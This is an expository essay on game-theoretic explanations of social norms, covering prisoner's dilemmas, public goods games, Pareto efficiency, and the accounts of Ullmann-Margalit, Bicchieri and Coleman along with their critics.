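# Norms as solutions to prisoner's dilemmas: sanctions, externalities and Pareto efficiency

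## The prisoner's dilemma, externalities and Pareto efficiency

A social norm is a rule of conduct that the members of a group hold one another to, such as a rule about queueing, keeping promises or sharing out chores. Most norms come with sanctions, which are penalties or rewards that people use to encourage compliance, such as a cold look, a word of thanks or exclusion from the group. Social scientists have long asked why groups have norms, and one influential answer comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

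The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave a version of this answer in 1977, and the sociologist James Coleman gave another in 1990. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents both together. Both theorists argue that when each person's best choice harms the others, self-interest leads the group to an inefficient outcome, one that every member likes less than some other outcome the group could have had. They argue that a norm with sanctions restores efficiency by making people bear some of the harm they cause.

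The thesis makes one claim about what norms do and another about why they exist. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, because a norm could have all the benefits its defenders claim and still have arisen for an unrelated reason. Hechter and Opp, in the *Introduction* to a volume of studies on norms, call the view that people create norms to curb harmful side effects "virtually canonical" among rational choice theorists. They add that its supporters claim only that the norms that do emerge tend to be beneficial, not that every useful norm will emerge. Some critics dispute even this. Elster (1989), in *Social Norms and Economic Theory*, argues that many social norms benefit nobody.

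### The two-person game

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same bargain. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can bring only a minor firearms charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering the game, which they studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the game easier to explain to an audience of psychologists.

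Without the story, the game has two players, Row and Column, who each choose to cooperate (stay silent) or to defect (confess). They choose at the same time and cannot make a binding agreement. Four letters stand for the possible payoffs to a player: T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the payoff when both defect; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. (P is short for "punishment", but it has nothing to do with sanctions.) Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the payoffs are these, Row's first:

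| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for Column. Row doesn't need to know what Column is like or predict what Column will do, because knowing her own payoffs is enough. Talking beforehand would not change this, since a promise to cooperate doesn't alter either player's payoffs.

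Two players who follow this reasoning both defect and get 2 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only his or her own choice. A player who switched to cooperation would drop from 2 to 0. None of the other three outcomes is an equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either can go from 3 to 4 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 2 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each.

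With these numbers, the players could not do better by taking turns, with one defecting today and the other tomorrow. Each would average (4 + 0)/2 = 2, no more than if both always defected. Some authors define the game to require that R be at least the average of T and S, so that mutual cooperation is the best arrangement the two can share equally.

The dominance argument applies to a single play. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the colleagues did not defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, replied that this was no evidence against defecting in a game played once. He also saw that when the number of rounds is open-ended, each player can threaten to answer a defection by defecting in every later round, and that cooperation under this threat can be an equilibrium. Repetition can therefore produce some of the cooperation that Ullmann-Margalit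 and Coleman attribute to norms. It also makes norms harder to detect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on norms points out, defection in a repeated dilemma is both the offence and the penalty, and an observer who sees only the moves may be unable to tell one from the other.

### The many-person game

Most of the situations that people regulate with norms involve more than two of them. The usual model for these is the public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool that the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. The economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version with four players who each receive 20 tokens and decide, all at once, how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put in nothing. A player who contributes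 *g* tokens therefore earns

20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the total that all four contribute).

If everybody keeps everything, each player has 20 tokens. If everybody contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If three contribute everything and one keeps everything, the project holds 60 and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors end with 24 each, while the free rider ends with 44 because he also kept his 20 tokens.

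The choice facing one player, when the others each contribute all or nothing, looks like this:

| Others who contribute all 20 | Payoff from keeping 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more tokens by keeping their tokens than by contributing them. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant choice, as defecting is in the two-person game. But if all four players contribute nothing, each finishes with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have if everyone contributed everything.

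A player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6. The other three players gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, which leaves the group as a whole 0.6 better off. Economists call this benefit to the others an externality, meaning a cost or benefit to other people that the person causing it neither pays for nor is paid for. Fehr and Gächter state the general condition for the dilemma as *a* < 1 < *na*, where *n* is the number of players and *a* is what each of them gets from a contributed token. Under this condition, a contribution benefits the group but not the person who makes it. If *a* were above 1, contributing would pay for itself and there would be no dilemma. If *na* were below 1 (with four players, if *a* were below 0.25), each contribution would leave the group worse off, and nobody should want one.

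A player who keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing gains 12 and deprives the others of 24. In the two-person game, defecting also benefits the defector at the other player's expense, but the amounts depend on what the other player does. If the other player cooperates, the defector gains 1 and the other player loses 3. If the other player defects, each of these amounts is 2. In both games people make the harmful choice because someone else bears the harm. This is why Coleman could build a theory of norms on externalities and arrive so close to Ullmann-Margalit, who started from the prisoner's dilemma.

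### What "efficient" means

Efficiency here is meant in a technical sense that goes back to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because moving to mutual cooperation raises both players' payoffs from 2 to 3.

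Pareto efficiency rules out waste, but an efficient outcome may or may not be fair. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of an economics textbook, works through a prisoner's dilemma between two farmers, Anil and Bala, who choose between a harmless method of pest control and a pesticide that damages the neighbour's crop. Three of the four outcomes are Pareto-efficient, including the two in which only one farmer uses the pesticide. The same holds for the payoffs above. When Row defects and Column cooperates, Column gets 0, but the outcome is efficient because Row gets 4, the highest possible payoff, and any change would make Row worse off.

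Whether a norm produces a Pareto improvement depends on how people would behave without it. Suppose a group of four starts with everyone keeping their tokens and ends with everyone contributing. Each person's payoff rises from 20 to 32, which is a Pareto improvement. If the group instead starts with three contributors and one free rider, and a norm makes the free rider contribute, the three gain 8 each but his payoff drops from 44 to 32. The group's total rises from 116 to 128, but this is not a Pareto improvement because one person loses. Even before the change, the contributors had 24 each and the free rider had 44, all more than the 20 they would have had if nobody contributed. The claim that norms restore efficiency is therefore strongest when the alternative is general defection. Where most people already cooperate, a defender of the norm has to appeal to the group's total or to fairness,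 which are different standards.

### Norms, conventions and laws

Some useful rules solve coordination problems rather than prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each gets 3 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 if they collide. Either way of passing is a Nash equilibrium. The drivers have no conflict of interest and only need to settle on one. Once the rule is to keep right, a driver who expects others to follow it wants to follow it too, so it needs little enforcement beyond the prospect of a crash.

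In the public goods game, by contrast, believing that everybody else will follow the rule doesn't make following it more attractive. A player who is sure that the other three will contribute still earns 44 by keeping and 32 by contributing. *Of Social Norms and Sanctioning*, a survey by Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir for designers of systems of interacting software agents, calls rules like which side of the road to drive on "conventional norms". It reserves the term "essential norms" for rules that deal with a conflict between individual and collective interests, and these are the norms that the thesis about sanctions concerns.

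Conventions and norms are harder to separate than the two games suggest. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005) observe in *Norms in Law and Economics* that once everyone expects motorists to drive on the right, people come to think of driving on the left as immoral as well as foolish, and the convention has then become a norm. Conversely, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has argued that an established norm of cooperation turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. People who expect others to cooperate, and who believe that others expect it of them, may come to prefer cooperating. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, although mutual defection remains one as well. If she is right, expectations sustain much of the cooperation that Coleman attributed to sanctions, and a norm can collapse simply because people stop expecting others to follow it.

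Scholars disagree on what a norm is. Hechter and Opp sort the definitions into two groups. The first requires a sense of obligation, a belief that people ought to act in a certain way whatever the consequences for themselves. The second requires only that people regularly act that way and that those who do not are punished. McAdams and Rasmusen list gossip, insults, shunning, boycotts, damage to property and violence as punishments, and esteem as a reward. They also count guilt, a penalty that people impose on themselves. A player whose guilt outweighs the 12 tokens gained by free riding will contribute even when nobody is watching, so a group that has taught its members to feel guilty may cooperate a great deal with little visible punishment.

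Fehr and Gächter give an example of the rougher kind. During the oil crisis of 1979, long queues formed at American petrol stations and some drivers pushed in. An orderly queue is a public good. Everyone gains from it, but each driver would gain more by pushing in, and if all of them try, the result is chaos and on average nobody gets served sooner. Other motorists reacted on their own initiative with shouting and fistfights, and someone shot one of the queue-jumpers dead.

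Lawmakers design laws deliberately, write them down and attach particular penalties, and a specialised bureaucracy enforces them. Social norms, as Hechter and Opp describe them, are often spontaneous and unwritten, with vague boundaries. A rule can be both a law and a social norm. Setman and Kelly (2020) note that formal law sometimes contains a community's informal rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. The difference that matters for the prisoner's dilemma is who enforces the rule. Elster writes that officials enforce the law out of self-interest, because they lose their jobs if they don't. Social norms depend on ordinary members of the community, who have no such job to lose and may end up worse off for enforcing them.

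## Ullmann-Margalit's account of prisoner's dilemma norms

In *The Emergence of Norms*, Ullmann-Margalit argues that certain types of norm are possible solutions to problems that certain types of situation pose. She examines prisoner's dilemmas, coordination problems such as choosing a side of the road, and situations of inequality, in which one party is better placed than another and wants to keep its advantage. She calls the rules that get people to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma "PD norms".

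### Rational reconstruction

Ullmann-Margalit's method is "rational reconstruction". She describes a situation in which people would have a use for a norm, and then gives a plausible account of how the norm might have arisen there. She did no historical or empirical research into where these norms come from. In *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of the book's paperback edition, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes her description of it as "an essay in speculative sociology". Since the account concerns what could have happened, evidence that a particular norm began in some other way does not refute it.

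The account also concerns types of norm. The Polish philosopher Miłowit Kuniński observes that more specific norms are a matter for narrative history. For example, rational reconstruction might explain why armies have rules against desertion, but not why one army shot its deserters and another flogged them.

Ullmann-Margalit uses "norm" to mean a regular pattern of behaviour that people are under significant social pressure to follow. They also believe that society could not function properly without it, and they expect it to conflict at times with what they want for themselves. Promise-keeping fits this description well, because a promise matters most when the person who made it would rather break it.

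### The main proposition

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma, so the participants need some way to keep it from decaying into mutual defection. Ullmann-Margalit's answer is "a norm, backed by appropriate sanctions", which stabilises cooperation. She says the situation generates the norm in the sense that the norm solves a problem the situation poses.

According to Ullmann-Margalit, norms become more important the larger and less definite the class of people involved, and the more often they face the dilemma. Two people can sometimes manage without a norm because they can talk, watch each other and settle on an arrangement. Sunstein's review gives the examples of paying income tax, voting in a general election, keeping a promise and not cutting across a neighbour's well-tended lawn. The lawn's owner can't negotiate with everyone who might walk past, but a general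 rule covers strangers too.

Ullmann-Margalit adds a condition of individual insignificance, that no one person's act makes a noticeable difference to the result. One person walking across a lawn leaves no mark, though a few hundred will wear a path. In Fehr and Gächter's four-player game, by contrast, each token a player kept noticeably reduced every other player's payoff, by 0.4 tokens.

When a single act has an insignificant effect, people lose two ordinary reasons to cooperate. Selfish people need not fear that others will respond to their defection by defecting too, because nobody will notice its effect. Kind people have little reason to refrain either, since one more crossing hurts nobody. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, expects benevolent people to cooperate less, or not at all, in large anonymous groups where single acts have insignificant effects, but expects people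 who follow a norm to cooperate as before.

Soldiers waiting for an attack are in a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the more a soldier fears defeat, the more he wants to escape, but he also has less reason to stay if he expects victory without his help. If every soldier reasons this way and expects the others to do the same, the whole line may run before the enemy has engaged.

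People often respond to such reasoning by asking "What if everyone did that?" The argument is weak, because a woman crossing the lawn can truthfully reply that not everyone will, and that her crossing won't make them. Sunstein calls it logically faulty but widespread, and reports that Ullmann-Margalit thought it reflected the psychological power of PD norms, and hence their usefulness. Defecting is always better for a person who compares only her own two options, but the question leads her to compare everyone defecting with everyone cooperating. A group whose members habitually think this way will cooperate more.

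### The mortarmen's dilemma

Her best-known example has two soldiers manning a gun as the enemy advances. Each can stay or flee. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, the gun covers a mountain pass. If both soldiers stay, they will certainly stop the enemy, but each has a significant chance of injury. If both flee, the enemy takes the pass, overtakes them and holds them prisoner for the rest of the war. If only one stays, he dies in the fighting, and the other has just enough time to escape unhurt. The numbers below rank these outcomes for each soldier, from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst, with the first soldier's rank first.

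| | Second soldier stays | Second soldier flees |
|---|---|---|
| **First soldier stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First soldier flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each soldier would rather escape unhurt (3) than risk injury (2) if the other stays, and would rather be taken prisoner (1) than die (0) if the other flees. Both therefore flee and spend the war as prisoners, although both would have preferred to hold the pass.

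Adrian Piper's (1988) *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit’s The Emergence of Norms* quotes the book's statement of the task, which is to change the situation, or the desirability of its outcomes, so that fleeing is no longer the dominant choice. Ullmann-Margalit considers three ways of doing this: minelaying, discipline and honour.

Laying mines behind the gun changes the soldiers' options, because a soldier can still run but can no longer run to safety. In the encyclopedia's version of the story, the soldiers chain each other to the gun, so they cannot run at all. Neither device requires the soldiers to want anything different, or anyone to watch them.

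Discipline leaves soldiers able to flee but attaches an external penalty to fleeing. A soldier who escapes the enemy then faces a court martial, provided that somebody catches deserters and carries out the threat. If he fears the penalty more than injury, he will stay at the gun if his partner stays, but perhaps not if his partner has already gone, because staying then means certain death.

Honour changes what the soldiers want. A soldier who would be ashamed to abandon his partner no longer ranks escaping alone first. If he would rather hold the pass with his partner than escape without him, he has a reason to stay whenever he expects his partner to stay, even if nobody will find out what he did. But somebody has to instil this sense of honour in him long before the battle.

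A minefield can serve the same function as a norm, but it is not a norm. Discipline and honour are closer to what people ordinarily mean by norms, and a real norm may rely on both outside pressure and conscience. Sunstein complains that the book often speaks of social pressure and leaves open whether people would follow norms if nobody were watching. He thinks most of us would follow PD norms even then. He says people pay their taxes because it is the right thing to do, not because others would think less of them if they didn't.

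### Dilemmas worth keeping

Ullmann-Margalit points out that it can make sense for norms or laws to keep people in a prisoner's dilemma when the dilemma is good for everyone except the players. For example, two firms that sell the same product would both profit from agreeing on a high price, but each gains by undercutting the other. If both undercut, they earn less and their customers pay less. Antitrust law keeps the firms in this dilemma by forbidding the agreement.

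For the two firms alone, price competition is Pareto-inefficient, because both would earn more by keeping prices high. But high prices would hurt customers, whose losses are missing from the firms' payoff table. Once those losses are included, moving to the high price is no longer a Pareto improvement. The prosecutor who keeps two suspects in separate cells is also preserving a dilemma for the sake of outsiders. Piper lists refusing to betray a fellow prisoner among the book's norms of honour. That norm solves the prisoners' problem, but leaves anyone who wants them convicted worse off. Showing that a norm solves a prisoner's dilemma therefore shows that it benefits the players, but its effect on everyone else needs a separate argument.

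Other norms stop people from making bargains that would benefit both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of selling oneself into slavery. The slave might be able to pay off his debts and the master would get his housework done, yet morality and law forbid the sale. This prohibition is hard to explain if moral norms exist to secure mutual advantage.

### Whether norms can emerge from dilemmas

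Piper finds several different claims in the book about how norms emerge. In some passages, Ullmann-Margalit seems to say only that norms match dilemmas as solutions match problems. Elsewhere she seems to say that the dilemmas are necessary for the norms to arise, that the norms result from the dilemmas, or that the norms function to prevent the worst outcome. Piper's main objection applies to all the claims about origin.

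Suppose that both soldiers are wholly self-interested and agree to stay. When the attack comes, each has the same reason to break the agreement as he had to flee before he made it. Suppose instead that each comes to believe that staying is rational. Neither can be sure that his partner has reached the same conclusion, and a soldier who stays alone dies. Piper calls this a "sealed dilemma", because no strategy can get the players out of it as long as they have the motives the theorist stipulated. Giving them a sense of honour gets them out by changing those motives, which in Piper's terms dissolves the problem instead of solving it. If nothing within the dilemma could have produced the new motive, the norm must have come from outside it.

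Piper also notes that physical danger and military punishment would get the soldiers to stay, just as honour would. She asks why a dilemma should generate internalised norms when these other remedies would work. She also sees no reason to suppose that people were ever without norms. In her view, the book assumes without argument that self-interest comes before shared norms in people's motivation.

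The argument about sealed dilemmas is stronger against honour than against minelaying. Two selfish soldiers who think ahead can see that they will hold the pass if both have mines behind them, and will end up in prison if neither does. Both prefer holding the pass, so both have a selfish reason to want the mines. Since the mines trap them equally, neither can hope to keep his partner there while staying free to leave, though each may prefer to leave the minelaying to the other. Honour is harder to want for selfish reasons. A selfish soldier would be glad if honour kept his partner at the gun, because he could then escape unhurt, but he has no such reason to want a sense of honour himself. Even if he had a reason, seeing that honour would be useful would not make him honourable.

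Repetition can also bring selfish players to cooperate, but it is no help to two soldiers who face the dilemma once.

A separate objection is that what a norm does may not explain why it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on norms cites Elster for the point that a norm may serve some social goal, but that this is usually not why it emerged. To explain a norm by its benefits, one has to show that the benefits helped bring it about or keep it going. For example, people may have seen the benefits and acted on them, or groups with the norm may have outlasted groups without it.

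In *Norms of Cooperation*, Bicchieri (1990) calls the step from a norm's existence to its social purpose a *post hoc* fallacy. She adds that more than one norm can usually achieve a social goal, so the goal cannot explain why a group has the norm it has. Suppose, for example, that the numbers in the mortarmen's table measure how much they value each outcome, instead of only ranking the outcomes. The soldiers could throw two dice before the battle and agree that the first may flee on a total of six or less, and the second on seven or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that this agreement is worth 1.25 to the first soldier and 1.75 to the second. Both figures are lower than the 2 that each gets if both stay, but higher than the 1 that each gets if both flee. A dice norm would therefore also be an improvement, so we can't infer which norm the soldiers will have from their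 need for one.

In some cases people cannot describe the goal without referring to the norm. Bicchieri's example is revenge in Sicily, where until not long ago a man who "dishonoured" another man's daughter or sister had to marry her or be killed. A cash payment would have avoided bloodshed, but nobody would have accepted one as restoring the family's honour, because taking money was not revenge. The norm itself defined what counted as restoring honour, so the wish to restore honour cannot explain why the norm existed.

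In a passage that Piper quotes, Ullmann-Margalit says that her account of how norms arise consists in the connection between problem and solution, and is not "a detailed description of some mechanism". This is a fair reply to critics who want historical evidence. It is less convincing as a reply to Piper's objection that selfish players have no route to honour, because even an account of how something could have happened needs a possible route from the beginning to the end.

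Sunstein asks whether it would be simpler and better to drop the causal claims, even as hypotheses, and to speak only of what norms do. He finds the discussion of PD norms "broadly convincing" when it is read this way, as claiming that norms solve dilemmas without claiming that dilemmas explain norms. He also suggests a possible defence of the causal claim: a norm's function may have something to do with its emergence, or at least with its stability over time. He thinks the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, points this way. But these questions are empirical, he says, and rational reconstruction was never meant to supply empirical evidence.

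### Conditional preferences

Bicchieri's later theory explains how someone could prefer to cooperate without being unusually selfless or afraid of punishment. She defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know of and prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others may punish or reward them. A norm in this sense can exist while nobody obeys it, if people would be willing to obey but doubt that others will.

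She thinks people meet normative expectations for different reasons. Some fear punishment, some want to please, and others accept the expectation as reasonable, so sanctions don't influence them. When people act anonymously and nobody can sanction them, she argues, a norm survives only if enough members of the group find the expectation reasonable. Whether people feel guilty about breaking a norm also depends on whether they find the expectation reasonable. A man who lives among liars and learns that they expect him to tell the truth will probably think they have no right to expect it and feel no guilt about lying.

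If the two mortarmen follow a norm of standing by one's comrade, and their expectations satisfy her conditions, her ranking gives them this table:

| | Second soldier stays | Second soldier flees |
|---|---|---|
| **First soldier stays** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **First soldier flees** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each soldier now does best to stay if his partner stays and to flee if his partner flees, so neither choice is dominant and the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game with two equilibria. Suppose again that the numbers measure value, and let *q* be the probability that the partner will stay. Staying is worth 3*q* and fleeing is worth *q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − *q*, so a soldier should stay if he thinks *q* is more than one half. With the original payoffs, staying was worth 2*q* and fleeing 1 + 2*q*, so fleeing was better however much he trusted his partner.

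A soldier may not know whether his partner is a norm follower or a selfish man still playing the original game. Bicchieri argues that a norm follower will cooperate if he thinks his partner is likely enough to be one too. If he then sees his partner defect, he will revise that estimate and may go back to defecting himself.

Bicchieri largely concedes Piper's logical point. She prefers to say that norms "transform" games like the prisoner's dilemma rather than "solve" them, and she accepts that for some players the transformation never happens. But the objection matters less on her account, because she does not stipulate that the players are selfish. The sums of money or years in prison may have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma while the players' preferences do not, and researchers can investigate what those preferences are. She proposes an experiment to distinguish norm followers from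 benevolent people, in which a player must either exploit the other player or be exploited. A benevolent player should prefer to be exploited if the loss is not too great, while someone who cooperates only because of a norm would see no reason to accept exploitation.

Conditional preferences explain how a norm lasts once people expect one another to follow it, but not how that expectation begins, since both soldiers fleeing is also an equilibrium. In her 1990 article, Bicchieri had already made this criticism of Ullmann-Margalit and of the philosopher David Lewis, whose theory of conventions also treats norms as equilibria. She argued that games with dominant strategies are poor models of how norms emerge, because a player with a dominant strategy can choose without expecting anything of the others, while following a norm depends on what one expects of them.

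She proposed that people learn norms of cooperation in small groups, and that the norms then spread to larger populations through an evolutionary process. Patterns are hard to learn in a large population, where a person sees only the overall result of what everyone does. In a small community, people know who has cheated them and will not help someone with a bad reputation, so even a selfish member may do well to return favours and pay debts.

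Whether a norm survives also depends on how many people break it. Bicchieri imagines a community with a strict norm of telling the truth. If one foreigner arrives and lies all the time, the members will treat him with hostility or shut him out. If a large group of liars moves in, the norm will probably disappear, because people who no longer expect the truth have little reason to tell it or to punish those who don't.

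## Coleman's account of externalities and the demand for norms

Ullmann-Margalit began with a type of game and looked for a rule that would solve it. Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), began with individuals who have interests and control some of the things other people want. He complained that many social theorists start from norms and treat people as products of them. These theorists use the norm as "a convenient device for explaining individual behavior" (quoted in *Coleman on the elementary actor*, 2012) but leave the norm itself unexplained. According to Tajima's (田島, 2016) study of Coleman's theory, *コールマン社会規範論における「行為の外部性」、「関連した他者」及び「社会的関係」*, he was also dissatisfied with rational choice theorists who thought they could do without norms.

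In chapter 10 of the book, Coleman explains when people come to want a norm. In chapter 11, he explains how they come to enforce one, which depends on who will bear the burden of enforcement. On his account, people create and maintain norms on purpose, because they expect to gain if others observe them or to lose if others break them. This gives him a reply to Elster's point that a norm's usefulness doesn't explain its existence.

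### The right to control an action

Coleman says that a norm about an action exists when people other than the person acting hold the socially accepted right to control it. Suppose that passengers on a train generally agree that each person may decide whether to smoke. Anyone who objects can then only ask a smoker to stop as a favour. If the passengers come to agree that others may tell a smoker to put his cigarette out, a norm exists, even if a particular smoker is strong enough to ignore them. A stronger passenger has the power to stop him in either case, but she has the right to do so only if the norm exists.

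Opp (2018), in *Externalities, Social Networks and the Emergence of Norms*, defines such a right as a consensus in the group, not necessarily written down, that people may apply sanctions. This definition raises the question of whether the smoker himself has to be part of the consensus. Tajima cites a passage in which Coleman observes that people who rebuke someone often rely on the offender's tacit acceptance that he did wrong. They may also expect like-minded people to approve when they hear about it later.

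*Rechte und Normen als soziale Tatsache*, a German article on Coleman's theory, argues that norms cannot be defined in terms of rights, and that norms must themselves be able to produce rights. If passengers have a right to rebuke smokers only because there is a norm about smoking, defining the norm by that right is circular. This circularity is less of a problem for Coleman's account of the demand for norms, because that account starts from harms that people can suffer before any norm exists.

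### When people want a norm

Coleman's first principle states when a demand for a norm arises. It has three conditions:

- An action has "similar externalities for a set of others".
- A market in rights to control the action cannot easily be set up.
- No single person can profitably buy control of the action.

Coleman's example of a harmful externality is smoking beside people who dislike smoke. Suppose a man smokes on a terrace he shares with three neighbours. Smoking is worth 5 units of money to him and costs each neighbour 3. The harm is similar for all three, a condition that Opp suggests Coleman included because a joint or strong interest in a norm arises only when an action affects many people.

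The neighbours might try paying the smoker to stop. He would want at least 5, and no neighbour would pay more than 3, so none of them can profitably buy control alone. Two of them could pay 2.50 each, but the third would then enjoy the clean air for nothing, so each would prefer to let the other two pay.

A regular market in giving up cigarettes is even less likely. Opp notes that offering a smoker money to stop is unusual and that people frown on it. Such a market would also attract people who did not want to smoke, since anyone could light up next to a non-smoker and wait for an offer.

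Coleman's example of a beneficial externality is a householder who clears the snow from his pavement. Everyone who walks past benefits, and the problem is now how to encourage the action. The householder would like compensation, but he can't easily charge people for walking by, and none of them gains enough to make it worth stopping to negotiate.

The public goods game also meets all three conditions. A player who wanted to buy another's contribution of 20 tokens would have to pay at least the 12 tokens the contributor loses by making it, and would get only 8 back. The three beneficiaries gain 24 tokens between them, so they could cover the 12 tokens together, but each would prefer the other two to pay.

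When a prisoner's dilemma involves only two people, Coleman thinks they can solve it without a norm by exchanging control of their actions. In the two-person game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, Row would then choose Column's move. She would make Column cooperate, because that gives her a higher payoff whatever her own move is (3 instead of 0 if she cooperates, and 4 instead of 2 if she defects). Column would make Row cooperate for the same reason, so both would get 3.

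The standard dilemma rules out such an exchange because the players cannot make binding agreements. Coleman adds that two people can often find a way to bind themselves. The soldiers who chain each other to the gun, for example, have in effect exchanged control over whether they run away.

Exchanges between pairs do not help in the four-player game. If two players exchange control and make each other contribute while the others keep their tokens, the pair get 16 each, less than the 20 they would have had without the exchange. Three players with such a pact would get 24 each, but the fourth would get 44. A rule that applies to everyone is attractive here because each player would rather stay out of the pact and let the others make it.

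Players who want a norm won't necessarily get one. Coleman says only that externalities "create a basis for a norm". The three neighbours may all want a norm against smoking on the terrace and still go on sitting in the smoke.

### Bargains and taxes

Economists have two standard remedies for externalities, and both help to show what is distinctive about a norm. Arthur Pigou proposed the first, a tax on a harmful action equal to the harm it does to others. In the terrace example, the tax would be 9. The smoker would stop, because smoking is worth only 5 to him. If it were worth 12, he would smoke and pay the tax, which would also be efficient because he would gain more than his neighbours lost.

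It is hard to know how large the tax should be. In *Can Coase or Pigou stop my friend from smoking?*, the newsletter writer andresdeloera tries to design a tax for his friend Robby. He doesn't know how many cigarettes Robby would smoke if nobody minded, and under some schemes Robby would have a reason to lie about it.

The second remedy comes from Ronald Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost". According to the introduction to *Coase excerpts from Problem of Social Cost*, Coase held that clearly defined property rights work at least as well as Pigou's taxes, because they give the people affected a reason to settle the matter themselves. He also pointed out that the harm is reciprocal. The smoke harms the neighbours, but stopping it would harm the smoker, so the aim is to avoid the greater harm.

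If bargaining costs nothing, the smoker will stop smoking no matter who holds the right. If he has the right to smoke, the neighbours would pay up to 9 to stop him and he would accept anything above 5, so they can make a deal. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, he would have to pay them at least 9 for something worth 5 to him, so he doesn't smoke. The initial right determines whether the neighbours have to pay him, which matters a good deal to the people on the terrace, but it doesn't change the amount of smoke.

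Bargaining takes time and effort, and Coleman's theory of norms applies where this prevents a deal. People disagree about how often that happens. *Government v. Coase*, an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concedes that smoking doesn't fully meet Coase's conditions but argues that it comes closer than most people recognise. A restaurant is a plausible example. Its owner can decide whether customers may smoke, and will lose business if she decides badly, so non-smokers don't need to negotiate with each smoker. A shared terrace or a public pavement has no such owner.

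A norm resembles Coase's solution in that it settles who has the right to control the action, but the neighbours don't buy this right from the smoker. If everyone comes to agree that they may stop him, he loses control of his smoking and receives nothing in return. A norm also resembles Pigou's tax in that it penalises the harmful action. But a tax of 9 gives the government 9 to spend, whereas an evening of hostile silence may hurt the smoker just as much without raising any money.

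### Targets and beneficiaries

In Coleman's terms, a norm's targets are the people whose actions it regulates, and its beneficiaries are the people who gain when the targets comply. A norm is conjoint if the two groups are the same and disjoint if they are different. On a street where every householder also walks to the shops, a rule that householders must clear their own pavement is conjoint. If most of the walkers are commuters who live elsewhere, the same rule is largely disjoint.

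The rule "contribute all your tokens" is conjoint in the public goods game. Each player gives up some freedom of action. If nobody would contribute without the rule, each player gains more from the others' restraint than they give up, and ends with 32 instead of 20.

A ban on smoking would also be conjoint if all four people on the terrace smoked and disliked one another's smoke as much as the three neighbours do. Each would gain 5 from smoking and lose 9 from the smoke of the other three, for a net loss of 4. Smoking would still be each person's best choice, because giving it up would mean losing the 5 without reducing the others' smoke. A ban that everyone obeyed would raise each person's payoff from −4 to 0.

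With only one smoker, the ban is disjoint. His neighbours gain 9 between them and he loses 5, so the total rises by 4, but this is not a Pareto improvement because he is worse off. It becomes one only if the neighbours pay him between 5 and 9 in total. If each of the three pays him 2, he receives 6, and all four people end up 1 better off than without the ban.

The outcome in which nobody smokes is still Pareto-efficient, since letting the man smoke again would harm his neighbours more than he could compensate them for. A norm can therefore bring a group to an efficient outcome while leaving one member worse off, as when it makes a lone free rider contribute.

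Economists often use a weaker standard, on which a change is efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. The smoking ban passes this test. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, object that scholars who apply economics to law rely on a notion of efficiency other than Pareto's, which most economists accept. They point out that a court case always has a winner and a loser, so legal decisions can't be the win-win changes Pareto had in mind. Disjoint norms also create winners and losers, so they can't be win-win changes either.

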